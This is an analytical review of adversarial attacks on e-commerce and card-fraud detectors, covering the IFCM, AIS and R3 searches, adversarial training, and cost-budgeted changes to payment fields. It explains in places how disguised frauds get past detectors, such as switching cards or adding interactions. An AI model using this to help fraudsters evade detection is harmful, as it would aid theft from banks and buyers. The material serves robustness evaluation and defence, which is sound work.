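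IFCM is fast because it needs only one gradient per interaction, but the gradient only predicts how adding that interaction will change the score. Because the detector's input uses a logarithm, the prediction is least accurate for categories where the buyer has no interactions. If the rest of the network responded linearly, the gradient would overstate the effect of a first interaction by 44%, but that of an eleventh by less than 5%. This biases IFCM towards categories that are new to the buyer. The attack also never checks whether an addition lowered the score, and it can't undo one that later proves to be a poor choice.

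### AIS: remove, swap, then add

AIS ignores slopes and computes the actual score of each candidate. It considers three kinds of move, in this order for an L1 budget:

1. **Removal.** Take back one interaction that the attack added earlier. If some removal lowers the score, make the best one.
2. **Swap.** If no removal helps, take back one added interaction and add one in another category. If some swap lowers the score, make the best one.
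3. **Addition.** If no swap helps either, and the budget is not yet spent, add the one interaction that lowers the score most.

After each move, the attack starts again from removals, which come first because they free part of the budget. Swaps come second because they use none of it. The attack stops when no move lowers the score or when it reaches a set number of rounds. Every move must lower the score, so AIS can never return a record with a higher score than the original.

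If the attack has added interactions in m of n categories, there are m(n − 1) possible swaps, or 11,970 when m = 30 and n = 400. To limit the work, AIS ranks removals and additions separately by how each one alone affects the score, then combines only the best k of each. With k = 10, that leaves at most 100 swaps. Guo and colleagues say that k balances speed against the quality of the result, but they don't report the value they used.

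A made-up example with three categories and a budget of two shows what the swaps are for. The original fraud scores 0.90, and the detector flags anything above 0.50. Each row of the table gives the score after adding one interaction in that row's category, and the last three columns give the score after adding a second one.

| First interaction | No second | Second in A | Second in B | Second in C |
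|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Adding one interaction in B and one in C evades the detector, and no other combination does. An attack that adds the best single interaction at each step starts with A, which brings the score to 0.70. It then adds B, which brings the score to 0.65 and uses up the budget. An evaluator who relied on this attack would count the fraud as caught. IFCM would also add A and then B if its slopes ranked the categories in the same order as the actual scores.

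AIS with k = 3 also begins by adding A and then B. Removing either interaction would raise the score, so it tries swaps. Replacing A with C leaves B and C, with a score of 0.30. No further move lowers the score, so AIS stops, having evaded the detector.

The value of k matters even in this small case. Once the attack holds A and B, removing B raises the score to 0.70 and removing A raises it to 0.75, so removing B ranks first. With k = 1, AIS would consider only swaps that remove B, and these lead to 0.68 or 0.66. It would stop at 0.65, because the only swap that lowers the score removes A.

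Anyone reimplementing AIS will also need to correct an error in the printed algorithm. It defines the value of a move as the fall in the score, then selects the move with the minimum value, but the text calls for the largest fall. In the example, an attack that followed the printed version would start by adding C, the least useful addition, then swap it for B, add a second B, and swap one B for A. It would then hold A and B, choose the worst available swap, find that it raises the score, and stop at 0.65. The "min" appears in both the draft and the published paper. The code used in the experiments may or may not contain the error, but copying the printed version could turn a strong attack into a weak one without the implementer noticing.

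For an L2 budget, AIS first tries removals together with the swaps that reduce the L2 norm, such as moving an interaction from a category with three additions to an empty one. It ranks these by the fall in the score multiplied by the reduction in the norm. If none helps, it tries additions and the remaining swaps, ranked by the fall in the score divided by the increase in the norm. (The printed formula uses the norm of the whole record, while the text refers to the norm of the change.)

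AIS is better understood as a tool for the platform's own evaluators, who can query the detector as often as they like. Guo and colleagues class it as a black-box attack, because it needs only fraud scores, and argue that real fraudsters could use it, but that seems optimistic. Each time AIS adds an interaction, it needs the scores of about 400 possible additions, so adding 30 interactions to a single record takes at least 12,000 scores. A fraudster on a live platform would have to query the detector through real accounts, and would probably learn only whether each order went through.

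### R3: solve for fractions, then round

R3 is an optimisation-based attack, so it looks for fractional additions and adjusts all the categories together. The difficulty is staying within the budget.

R3 solves this by never working with the additions directly. It searches over two unrestricted lists of numbers, r and z, with one entry of each per category, and calculates the additions from them. For an L1 budget the formula is

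δᵢ = q × [ (tanh(rᵢ) + 1) / 2 ] × [ e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + … + e^zₙ) ]

These z values are variables of the attack and are unrelated to the detector's outputs z₀ and z₁. The last factor, the softmax function, turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, which divide the budget among the categories. The tanh factor lies between 0 and 1, so the attack can leave part of each share unused. With q = 10, shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and tanh factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the additions are 4.5, 1.5 and 0.2, which total 6.2. Whatever values r and z take, no addition is negative and the total can't exceed 10.

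For an L2 budget, the denominator is instead the square root of the sum of the e^(2zⱼ) terms, which keeps the L2 norm within q. R3 then minimises the fraud score over r and z with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable.

The final step turns the fractions into whole numbers. R3 picks a threshold between 0 and 1, rounds an addition up if its fractional part exceeds the threshold, and otherwise rounds it down. A lower threshold rounds more additions up, so R3 uses binary search to find the lowest threshold that keeps the result within the budget. Take q = 4 and additions of 1.7, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4. Rounding everything down gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, which leaves two interactions to spend. A threshold of 0.5 rounds up the 1.7 and the 0.6, for a result of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Any threshold below 0.4 would also round up the 0.4 and exceed the budget. (The published paper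 has the direction of the threshold reversed in its description, but the draft asks for the result closest to q.)

R3 rounds the fractions without checking how this changes the score. If its solution in the three-category example were 1.6 interactions in B and 0.4 in C, it would return two in B, which scores 0.70, even though a single swap would give the evasion at 0.30. An evaluator could reduce this risk by running AIS from R3's rounded answer, since AIS tries that kind of swap.

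Guo and colleagues developed the formulas because they considered projection, the method PGD uses to stay within its budget, too difficult under L1 and L2 budgets. Croce and Hein describe the L1 projection as a well-known computation whose time grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The L2 projection is simpler. It sets negative additions to zero, then scales everything down if the norm is too large. Neither would take much computation with 400 categories. The formulas are a legitimate choice, but a projected attack could feasibly have been used as a second optimiser for the same problem, and it might have succeeded on records where R3 got stuck.

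### How R3 differs from a penalty attack

R3 resembles the Carlini–Wagner attack, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced for images. Both use tanh and Adam, but they answer different questions. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. It minimises

size of the change + c × g(x + δ)

where g is zero or below exactly when the attack has succeeded. A small c favours small changes, which may fail to fool the classifier, and a large c favours success at the price of larger changes. The attack finds the smallest c that works by binary search, and solves the whole minimisation again for every value it tries. Its tanh formula keeps each pixel between black and full brightness but doesn't limit the total change.

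R3 searches for the lowest score possible within a fixed budget, which is necessary for measuring average precision under attack. An attack that only has to cross the threshold counts as successful once the score is just below it, even if a much lower score was possible.

Guo and colleagues adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack for comparison. They searched for the c that lowered the score most while keeping the change within the budget. The search used 16 values of c and 1,000 gradient steps, followed by five random starts with the best c. They also replaced g with z₁ − z₀ so that the attack would keep lowering the score. The attack's weak point is the search for c, which R3 doesn't need. A neural network's score isn't a convex function of its inputs, so a slightly different c can lead to a quite different solution, and binary search may not find one that uses the budget well.

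Using z₁ − z₀ also avoids a rounding problem. As printed, IFCM, AIS and R3 all work on the fraud score f, which hardly moves when it is very close to 1. This matters little for IFCM. The slope of the score in any category is f(1 − f) times the slope of z₁ − z₀, and f(1 − f) is the same for all categories, so a nearly flat score doesn't change the order of the categories. It matters more for AIS, because in 32-bit arithmetic the score rounds to exactly 1 once z₁ exceeds z₀ by more than about 17. If no single addition brings the score below 1, AIS finds no improvement and returns the record unchanged. An evaluator with access to the network can instead run the search on z₁ − z₀, which ranks records in the same order without the rounding.

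### Why the weaker attack does the training

Guo and colleagues compared the speed of their three attacks with that of four adapted from image recognition. FGM, a one-step attack, adds one interaction in each of the q categories with the lowest slopes. EAD, a penalty attack, penalises both the L1 size of the change and the square of its L2 size. C&W is their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Its variant, C&W-LS, assigns probabilities to the whole numbers from 0 to q in each category and penalises spreading the probability over several numbers. The table gives the average seconds per record.

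| Attack | L1, q = 10 | L1, q = 30 | L2, q = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 0.005 | 0.005 | – |
| IFCM | 0.037 | 0.103 | 0.125 |
| AIS | 39.9 | 129.1 | 137.9 |
| EAD | 71.8 | 89.5 | – |
| R3 | 143.9 | 161.2 | 159.9 |
| C&W-LS | 290.1 | 455.9 | 333.2 |
| C&W | 372.5 | 480.1 | 329.2 |

The running times of IFCM and AIS grow roughly in line with the L1 budget because both add interactions one at a time. R3 takes only 12% longer at a budget of 30 than at 10 because it adjusts every category at each step, regardless of the budget. At the largest L1 budget, AIS takes about 1,250 times as long as IFCM.

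Adversarial training multiplies these times by millions. For every fraud in a batch, Guo and colleagues chose L1 or L2 at random and ran the matching version of IFCM against the current model, with q = 30 or q = 6. The attacked copies joined the batch alongside the originals. Each fraud then contributed

(1 − γ) × loss on the original + γ × loss on the attacked copy

to the training loss, while legitimate transactions counted as usual. The weight γ, whose value they don't give, determines how much the training favours disguised frauds over undisguised ones.

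Training needs 7.5 million attacks. Running them one at a time, with half under each budget, would take about ten days with IFCM, 32 years with AIS and 38 years with R3.

Training passes over the data about five times, so attacking each of the 1.5 million frauds only once, before training, would cut the AIS figure to about six years. But the resulting examples would become less useful as the model changed.

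Testing takes far less computing time than training because the model no longer changes. The test data contained about 9,700 frauds. Attacking them all at an L1 budget of 30 would take one machine about two weeks with AIS, or about 18 days with R3. Twenty machines could run either attack in under a day.

Guo and colleagues conclude that AIS and R3 can't generate enough examples for adversarial training. That is true if every fraud in every batch needs one, but a developer could use the slower attacks for some frauds and IFCM for the rest. Using AIS for 1% of the frauds would take about 116 days on one machine, or little more than a day on a hundred. Guo and colleagues report no such experiment. They trained their detector only against IFCM, whose disguises never include a combination of changes that it could reach only by undoing an earlier one.

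R3 follows gradients, as IFCM does, but changes all the categories together. AIS uses no gradients and, like IFCM, builds its changes one interaction at a time. If training on IFCM's examples left the detector with misleading gradients, R3 could fail along with IFCM while AIS still found evasions. Both AIS and R3 outperformed IFCM on the ordinary detector at the largest L1 budget, so they can find disguises that IFCM misses, but they may not keep this advantage on a detector trained to resist IFCM.

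## Taobao's fraud detector: what the stronger attacks showed after adversarial training

At a budget of 30 added interactions, the L1 budget used in training, AIS and R3 each lowered the adversarially trained detector's average precision from 0.890 to 0.875, the same drop as IFCM caused. On the ordinary detector, the same budget lowered average precision from 0.892 to 0.409 with IFCM, 0.251 with R3 and 0.238 with AIS. Guo and colleagues conclude that adversarial training made the detector significantly more robust. A large improvement is the most likely explanation of their figures, but some of the attacks clearly searched poorly for ways to fool the trained detector, so a better search might lower its average precision below 0.875.

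Both detectors were tested on the same 300,000 transactions, which included about one fraud for every 30 legitimate purchases. Ranking the transactions at random would give an average precision of about 0.03.

### The measured benefit under each attack

The table gives average precision at an L1 budget of 30. The last column subtracts the ordinary detector's figure from the trained detector's.

| Test attack | Ordinary detector | Trained detector | Measured benefit |
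|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.892 | 0.890 | −0.002 |
| FGM (one step) | 0.787 | 0.892 | 0.105 |
| C&W-LS | 0.575 | 0.889 | 0.314 |
| C&W | 0.442 | 0.897 | 0.455 |
| IFCM (training attack) | 0.409 | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| EAD | 0.393 | 0.895 | 0.502 |
| R3 | 0.251 | 0.875 | 0.624 |
| AIS | 0.238 | 0.875 | 0.637 |

The measured benefit of adversarial training is six times as large under AIS as under FGM, and nearly all of the difference comes from the ordinary detector. Its average precision was 0.549 higher under FGM than under AIS, while the trained detector's was only 0.017 higher. FGM therefore understated the benefit by 0.532 relative to AIS. An evaluator who used only FGM, the one-step attack, would have thought the ordinary detector fairly safe and adversarial training only modestly useful.

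The weak attack here mainly hid the weaknesses of the undefended model, whereas weak attacks in the image experiments mainly hid those of the defended one. Both errors can occur together, and the table can't show how much testing with AIS overstates the trained detector's robustness.

A fair comparison uses the lowest average precision that any attack reached on each detector, even if the two figures come from different attacks. By this measure, the benefit of adversarial training is 0.153 at an L1 budget of 10, 0.442 at 20 and 0.637 at 30, and 0.670 at an L2 budget of 6. The benefit grows with the budget because the ordinary detector gets much worse while the adversarially trained one barely changes.

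These are still differences between two upper bounds. A detector that ranked every fraud below every legitimate transaction would have an average precision of 0.016 on this test set. At an L1 budget of 30, the true average precision could therefore be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.238 for the ordinary detector and from 0.016 to 0.875 for the adversarially trained one. In principle, the true benefit of adversarial training could be as low as −0.22.

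To cancel the benefit of adversarial training, a better attack would have to lower the trained detector's average precision from 0.875 by another 0.637. Switching from IFCM to AIS lowered the ordinary detector's average precision by 0.171. A further drop of that size would leave the trained detector at about 0.70, still far above the ordinary one. An undiscovered attack could cause a larger drop, but the finding that training helped is much more secure than the figure of 0.875.

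### Success rates on the ordinary detector

Guo and colleagues also measured how often attacked frauds got past the ordinary detector, with the threshold set at a fraud score of around 0.9. They used 1,000 frauds with no recorded interactions and 1,000 with some. The table gives success rates for five of the L1 attacks.

| Frauds and budget | FGM | EAD | IFCM | R3 | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
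| No history, q = 10 | 5.4% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 14.1% | 19.3% |
| No history, q = 20 | 11.1% | 58.5% | 58.4% | 81.4% | 84.9% |
| No history, q = 30 | 13.4% | 76.5% | 90.4% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Some history, q = 10 | 22.4% | 26.6% | 26.3% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Some history, q = 20 | 34.1% | 49.0% | 49.4% | 53.4% | 54.1% |
| Some history, q = 30 | 41.0% | 60.7% | 64.6% | 66.5% | 66.4% |

Frauds with no history were harder to disguise than the others with 10 added interactions, but much easier with 20. Most of AIS's advantage over IFCM came from this group. With 20 added interactions, AIS beat IFCM by 26.5 percentage points on frauds with no history and by 4.7 points on the others.

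One way to handle this split is to give empty records their own detector. Guo and colleagues tried this and found that it barely improved detection and made evasion easier. They don't explain why, but a fraudster could presumably choose between the two detectors by adding a single interaction.

The attacks compare differently on success rate and average precision. At a budget of 30, IFCM succeeded about 82% of the time and AIS about 87%, weighting the two groups by their shares of all frauds. The detector's average precision differed much more, at 0.409 under IFCM and 0.238 under AIS. Both attacks got most frauds below the threshold, but AIS must have pushed many of them further down the list. EAD and IFCM even rank in opposite orders on the two measures. At the same budget, average precision was lower under EAD, but IFCM had the higher success rate in both groups.

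An operator who refuses every order above a fixed threshold needs the success rate, but Guo and colleagues report it only for the ordinary detector.

### Signs of a poor search

They tested the trained detector at larger budgets than the ordinary one. These are its average precisions under the L1 attacks, compared with 0.890 when there was no attack.

| Attack | q = 10 | q = 20 | q = 30 | q = 40 | q = 50 |
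|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 0.882 | 0.885 | 0.892 | 0.902 | 0.901 |
| C&W | 0.889 | 0.892 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.900 |
| C&W-LS | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.887 |
| EAD | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| IFCM | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| R3 | 0.881 | 0.877 | 0.875 | 0.873 | 0.859 |
| AIS | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.875 | 0.874 | 0.873 |

Eleven of these 35 figures are above 0.890, as are six of the 20 for L2 budgets. In those 17 tests, the detector was better at finding fraud under attack than with no attack. Lowering a fraud's score can never raise average precision, so each of these attacks must have raised the scores of some frauds it was meant to disguise, even though it could have left those records unchanged. None of these attacks raised average precision on the ordinary detector. Guo and colleagues do not discuss this pattern or the other problems found by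 comparing their figures.

R3 produced some of the oddest results, leaving the trained detector with average precisions of 0.894, 0.895, 0.875 and 0.877 under L2 budgets of 4, 5, 6 and 7. AIS lowered average precision to 0.878 and 0.877 at budgets of 4 and 5, so R3 missed more effective disguises within those budgets. An evaluator who ran only R3 at a budget of 5 would have concluded that the attack had no effect. The small rise between budgets of 6 and 7 is another fault, since every change allowed at 6 is also allowed at 7.

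The rounding step may be responsible. In Guo and colleagues' earlier draft, R3 rounds to the result closest to the budget, regardless of its fraud score. C&W rounds in a similar way, and FGM always adds as many interactions as the budget allows. All three therefore tend to use the whole budget even where a smaller change would work better. IFCM and AIS can stop sooner, and average precision never exceeded 0.890 under either attack.

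If rounding is the cause, the trained detector has probably learned to treat some kinds of extra activity as suspicious, which would make sense after training on millions of frauds with 30 added interactions. The high figures for FGM, C&W and EAD would then be weak evidence of how well the detector resists a fraudster who avoids adding too many interactions.

### Few evasions left, or attacks that stall together

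AIS beat IFCM by 0.171 on the ordinary detector at a budget of 30. On the adversarially trained detector, AIS was slightly worse than IFCM at a budget of 10, no better at 20 or 30, and ahead by only 0.002 at 40 and 0.003 at 50. There are two possible explanations for why its advantage disappeared.

One explanation is that training removed most of the evasions, so the better search had little left to find. Three attacks that search in different ways reached the same average precision at the training budget, which supports this. Misleading gradients alone can't explain that result, because AIS doesn't use gradients.

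Training could plausibly have made the detector robust by teaching it to rely less on the interaction counts and more on the suspicion scores for the buyer and the item, which the attacks can't change. Such a shift would have barely hurt its performance without an attack, since its average precision there fell by only 0.002. The detector can't have stopped using the counts altogether, because then no attack could have changed its average precision, which ranged from 0.859 to 0.902.

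The other explanation is that evasions still exist but the attacks stop before reaching them. IFCM starts from the unaltered record and stops if every slope is positive. Training could therefore reduce its loss by making all the slopes around a fraud positive. IFCM would then return the original record unchanged, leaving training with nothing more to correct. AIS starts from the same record and takes only steps that lower the score, so it would usually stop there too.

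Suppose a fraudulent record scores 0.95 and the threshold is 0.90. Adding one or two interactions, in any categories, raises the score to 0.96, but adding one each in shoes, books and toys lowers it to 0.40. AIS tries each possible addition on its own. Each one raises the score, so AIS returns the record unchanged and never tries the three together. Its swaps don't help because it has added nothing to swap.

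*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) explains that an attack that improves one feature at a time is certain to find the best disguise if the score is a convex function of the features, but otherwise may reach only a local optimum. The paper's own attack of this kind restarts from random points to reduce that risk. IFCM and AIS, as Guo and colleagues describe them, have no restarts.

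Guo and colleagues chose adversarial training partly because Athalye and colleagues had found that it does not obscure gradients. That finding concerned image defences trained with attacks other than IFCM. One of those attacks, PGD, recomputes the gradient after every step, as IFCM does. This similarity is reassuring, but unlike PGD, IFCM does not start from a random point.

The best evidence that some stalling occurred is that, at a budget of 50, R3 lowered average precision to 0.859, while AIS lowered it only to 0.873 and IFCM to 0.876. R3, which changes all the categories together, must have found lower scores for some frauds than AIS did, even though AIS was free to make the same changes. We don't know whether stalling also occurred at a budget of 30, because R3 might have missed any disguises that AIS missed.

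Both explanations could be partly true, and the size of the improvement suggests that many evasions disappeared. A few easy measurements would have helped distinguish the two explanations. If IFCM and AIS typically stopped after two or three additions despite a budget of 50, stalling would be a serious concern. Restarting AIS from random disguises, or from R3's results, would test for stalling directly. With 400 categories, an evaluator could also score all 80,601 ways of adding up to two interactions for a sample of frauds.

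### Missing measurements

Without success rates for the trained detector, we can't tell how many disguised frauds would get past it. Average precision can fall only slightly even when a fairly large share of attacks succeed. Suppose the detector flags 8,200 frauds and 1,500 legitimate purchases, and an attack moves the 800 lowest-scoring flagged frauds from just above the threshold to just below it. If each falls behind no more than 100 additional legitimate purchases, average precision drops by less than 0.001, even though nearly 10% of the attacks succeeded.

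Guo and colleagues also report each attack separately. They could have combined the results without running new attacks, by taking the lowest score that any attack found for each fraud. Combining three attacks that each lower average precision by 0.015 would gain nothing if they all succeeded on the same frauds, but would lower it to roughly 0.845 if they succeeded on entirely different ones. The weaker attacks could contribute as well, because an attack that raised average precision overall may still have lowered the scores of some frauds.

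R3 may have had trouble with confident predictions, because it minimises the fraud score, which is almost flat near 1. Its optimiser, Adam, compensates for small gradients by rescaling its steps, but it can't compensate for gradients that round to zero. Guo and colleagues don't report how often this happened. C&W used the network's raw outputs and still performed worse than R3 on the trained detector under L1 budgets, but it also stayed within the budget in a different way. Running R3 on the raw outputs would separate the two effects.

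The budgets were small compared with what a fraudster could do. Legitimate buyers with any activity averaged 208 interactions in a month, and 55% of them had more than 100, at least twice the largest L1 budget tested. A fraudster who started with an empty account and could add about 200 interactions could copy an average buyer's whole history. Only the features outside the fraudster's control would then distinguish the fraud from a real purchase. The trained detector might still catch it using the suspicion scores, but a test with 50 interactions can't show whether it would.

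Guo and colleagues set small budgets to represent changes that take a fraudster little effort. Taobao's experts reviewed a sample of the disguises and confirmed that fraudulent sellers could carry them out. Their review doesn't establish that larger disguises would take too much effort.

Finally, the comparison doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs. Wong and colleagues found that the same settings could produce either a robust image classifier or a useless one, depending on the random seed. The Taobao method may be more stable, but a single average precision for each attack isn't enough to tell.

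### Deployment and later tests

Guo and colleagues report in a footnote that Taobao had used their adversarial training for its deployed detector since the 2018 Double 11, the platform's huge annual sale on 11 November. The decision indicates that the company considered the method practical and its effect on ordinary detection acceptable. The paper gives no figures for fraud caught, losses or attempted evasion before and after the change. Even a fall in fraud would have been hard to attribute to the new training, because fraudsters' tactics and the platform's other defences also change.

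*To Guard Against AI Attacks, First Think Like a Baddie*, AI Singapore's undated interview with Bo An, a co-author of the paper, adds no operational results. It also misstates the main finding, reporting a fall in average precision from 90% to 20% under attack as a fall in the share of malicious activity caught. The attack success rates imply that, under AIS with an L1 budget of 30, the ordinary detector still caught about one in eight of the frauds it had caught before.

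No outside group appears to have published a test of the Taobao detector or of training with IFCM. The closest later evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who studied a different detector and different training attacks. They found that training a neural network on PGD or FGSM examples made it worse at detecting payment fraud in a period when real fraudsters were falsifying their transactions.

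## Card fraud and decision trees: when the training attack is also the test

Guo and colleagues trained their detector against one attack and tested it with others. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), Melo, Bravo and colleagues used the same search to generate attacks for training and testing. Most of them worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Their card-fraud detector, trained on disguised frauds, was far more robust than an ordinary detector over a wide range of attack budgets, but they report no test of it against a different search.

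Their data came from a payment processing network. They kept every card with at least one fraud and 5% of the other cards, then dropped payments made with the card present. This left about 34 million transactions, 1.2% of them fraudulent. They used the first ten weeks for training, the next four for validation and the last six for testing.

They measured detection by partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve up to a false-positive rate of 1%, because fraud teams work at low false-positive rates to limit alerts. Dividing this area by 0.01 gives the average recall as the false-positive rate rises from 0 to 1%. On this scale, the ordinary detector scored 0.42, and random guessing would score 0.005. The detector's recall at the 1% limit was 0.58. Like average precision, partial AUC can't rise when an attack only lowers the scores of frauds.

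### Attacking a model without gradients

The detector consists of boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts transactions by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount exceeds 80 euros, and assigns a fixed value to each final group. Boosting adds up the values from many trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes such models as step functions with no gradient. Raising the amount from 60 to 79 euros may change nothing, while going from 80 to 81 changes the score abruptly. FGSM, PGD, IFCM and R3 have no gradient to follow here, so an attack has to try changes and see how the score changes in response.

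Estimating a slope from small changes in the input doesn't solve this problem. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tried it with an attack called ZOO on boosted trees that detect phishing websites. The model's accuracy under ZOO, averaged over a range of budgets, was 0.98, almost the same as without an attack. Under Square Attack, a random search, it was 0.36. ZOO used about 980 scores per record at each budget and Square Attack used 150, and giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference. The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, even though the test covered only 300 records in a single run.

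### From raw fields to engineered features

Most of the inputs to a card-fraud detector are numbers that the fraudster never enters. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) distinguishes raw features, such as the amount and the merchant's country, from aggregated features, which the detection system computes from the history of the card or the payment terminal. Feedzai's data includes about 250 features that experts designed for a production system, including counts and sums per card over various periods, and ratios between them.

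An attack that changes these features directly may produce a record that no series of payments could generate. Raising a card's 24-hour payment count from 5 to 12, for example, would require the fraudster to move several other payments into that period, which would also change other counts and sums. Carminati, Santini and colleagues warn in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020) that the required raw transaction may not exist, because the altered features can contradict one another.

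They measured attacks that ignored the domain constraints anyway, by imagining an insider who could feed altered features straight into a bank's system. Records altered by two gradient methods fooled the neural network used to compute the changes at least 98% of the time. The same records fooled a random forest, which averages many decision trees, only 16.1% of the time, and the changes were large. Ignoring the constraints therefore did not produce a strong attack on the trees.

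Melo and colleagues instead change the raw fields and recalculate the engineered features from them, a process they call attack propagation. Suppose a card's payments in the last hour total 1200, including a current payment of 100. If the fraudster lowers that payment to 50, the hourly sum becomes 1150, and any ratio or average that depends on the sum changes too. Switching to a new card number has a larger effect, because the card's history disappears and its payment count goes back to 1.

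The procedure has four steps:

1. Change fields such as location and network details.
2. Shift the time of the payment and update the counts and sums that depend on it.
3. Change the amount and update the features again.
4. If the fraudster changes cards, reset the features tied to the old one.

Changes to a payment's time are difficult to handle, because they alter which other payments fall into the same hour, day or week. Recomputing all the features exactly would be too slow during training, so Melo and colleagues estimated them. For busy groups, such as all of a large merchant's payments in a month, they looked up the average value at the new time. For small groups, such as one card's payments, they trained regression models on payments shifted by between a minute and a week, for which they had computed the exact features. They removed the features that these models predicted badly, which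 barely affected the ordinary detector's performance.

A successful evasion normally proves that the detector can be evaded, but the estimates weaken that proof. If an estimated feature is wrong, the detector may pass a record that the bank's own system would never have computed. Recomputing the features exactly for just the successful attacks would show whether those evasions are real, but Melo and colleagues don't report doing this. Their tests without time shifts largely avoid the problem.

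It's unclear how much propagation changes the measured robustness, since they ran no comparison without it. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, made that comparison for network intrusion detectors. Between 74% and 93% of altered records broke a rule linking their features, such as the rule that bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. Yet enforcing the rules changed detection under the strongest attack by less than four percentage points for all four models, at the budgets Zaro considered realistic. The effect could be larger for card fraud, because card histories link many payments and Zaro's rules only covered features within a single record.

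### What a disguise costs

The perturbation budget is a limit on the total cost of the changes to the raw fields. Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts about the relative difficulty of each change and set these costs:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| Card reset (new card number, other card details kept) | 33 |
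| Card switch (new number and new card details) | 49 |

Making every change as large as possible costs 100, or 82 without a time shift. Network details and location are cheap to change because a fraudster can hide behind a virtual private network. Changing the amount is expensive because each experiment risks getting a card blocked, and a smaller payment also brings in less money.

A budget of 30 is too small for a new card, but it lets the fraudster cut a payment from 100 euros to 2 and also change the location. The detector may miss that payment, but it would be worth little to most fraudsters.

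The formula for time is also odd, because it makes delaying a payment by one second cost more than faking its location. The cost rises with the logarithm of the delay in milliseconds, so if a week costs 18, a day costs about 16, a minute about 10 and a second about 6.

Melo and colleagues call the costs illustrative, and real behaviour may not match them. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a study of payment histories, found a cluster made up mostly of fraudsters adjusting their payments to get past controls, with a median of 4.8 minutes between attempts. In one history from the cluster, a rejected fraudster tried again with a new card but kept the same device and IP address. Changing the card has one of the highest costs in the table, yet the fraudster did that and skipped a change with one of the lowest. One case proves little, but a fraudster who already holds many stolen cards may well find it easier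 to use the next one than the costs suggest. Lunghi and colleagues make the opposite point about fraudsters with few cards, who have to use each attempt carefully.

### Random search beat a more elaborate attack

Melo and colleagues compared four searches on the ordinary detector. Random search needs only the detector's decision on each attempt. The other three choose their changes using the exact fraud score, which a real fraudster would rarely see.

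Random search changes each field or group of fields with a low probability and draws new values at random. It made 500 attempts per fraud and succeeded if any attempt evaded the detector.

Stochastic coordinate descent starts from the original record and goes through the fields in random order. For each field, it tries a set of values that fit within the budget. One version keeps the value that gives the lowest fraud score, and the other keeps the value with the best trade-off between cost and reduction in the score. The search stops when a full pass brings no improvement.

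Greedy search tries values for every field before each move, then makes the best change. This requires scoring more candidates per move, but the result doesn't depend on the order in which the fields are tried.

Random search evaded the detector for about 20% to 80% of frauds, depending on the budget. Its success rate jumped when the budget first allowed a card reset and again when it allowed a card switch. Both versions of coordinate descent did worse than random search except at the largest budget. Greedy search beat random search at nearly every budget.

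Melo and colleagues don't explain why coordinate descent did so badly, but the costs of the changes may be the reason. Suppose a fraud scores 0.90, the threshold is 0.50 and the budget is 35. Changing the location costs 4 and lowers the score to 0.85, while resetting the card costs 33 and lowers it to 0.40. If coordinate descent tries the location first, it accepts the small improvement and has too little budget left for the card reset. It never undoes the location change, because that would raise the score. Greedy search compares both changes and picks the card reset, and random search will probably try a card reset alone in one of its 500 attempts. The largest budget covers every change, so an early small improvement no longer rules out a better one, which would explain why coordinate descent caught up only at that budget.

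Greedy search can fall into a similar trap when the best single change uses up the budget.

An evaluator who had read only the descriptions could easily have picked coordinate descent over random search and overstated the detector's robustness. The paper doesn't report how many scores the other searches used, so part of random search's lead over coordinate descent might come from its 500 attempts. The comparison also covers only the ordinary detector, and attacks can rank differently on an adversarially trained one. On Taobao's detector, AIS lost almost all its advantage over IFCM after adversarial training.

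### Training against greedy search

Melo and colleagues chose greedy search for adversarial training. They attacked a share of the frauds in the training data, replaced the originals with the disguised versions, and continued boosting until performance on the validation data stopped improving. They then repeated the process, this time attacking the updated model.

Attacking a larger share of the frauds improved robustness faster at first, but final robustness was similar and detection of undisguised fraud fell more. They settled on 5%. If frauds were spread evenly over the 20 weeks, that is about 10,000 frauds per round, few enough for them to use the best of their searches, whereas Guo and colleagues had to use the fastest of theirs.

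On the test data, the ordinary detector's partial AUC fell quickly as the attacker's budget grew. Adversarial training prevented a drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the strongest attacks, the ordinary detector did no better than random guessing, while the adversarially trained detectors kept much of their performance.

When nobody attacked, adversarial training reduced average recall by 4% to 7%, or about two to three percentage points from a starting point of 0.42. This loss on the later test data was larger than the loss on the validation data, which was only 1% for a model trained at a budget of 30.

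Whether adversarial training is worthwhile despite this loss depends on how many fraudsters disguise their payments. Partial AUC is an average over frauds, so an operator can weigh the gain on disguised frauds directly against the loss on the rest. Suppose training improves detection by 30 points out of 100 on disguised frauds and reduces it by 4 to 7 points on the others. If all missed frauds cost the same, the gain outweighs the loss once the share of frauds with a moderately strong disguise exceeds 12% to 19%, depending on the size of the loss. Lunghi and colleagues warn that a bank that overestimates the threat will keep accepting false alarms and missed ordinary frauds in exchange for robustness.

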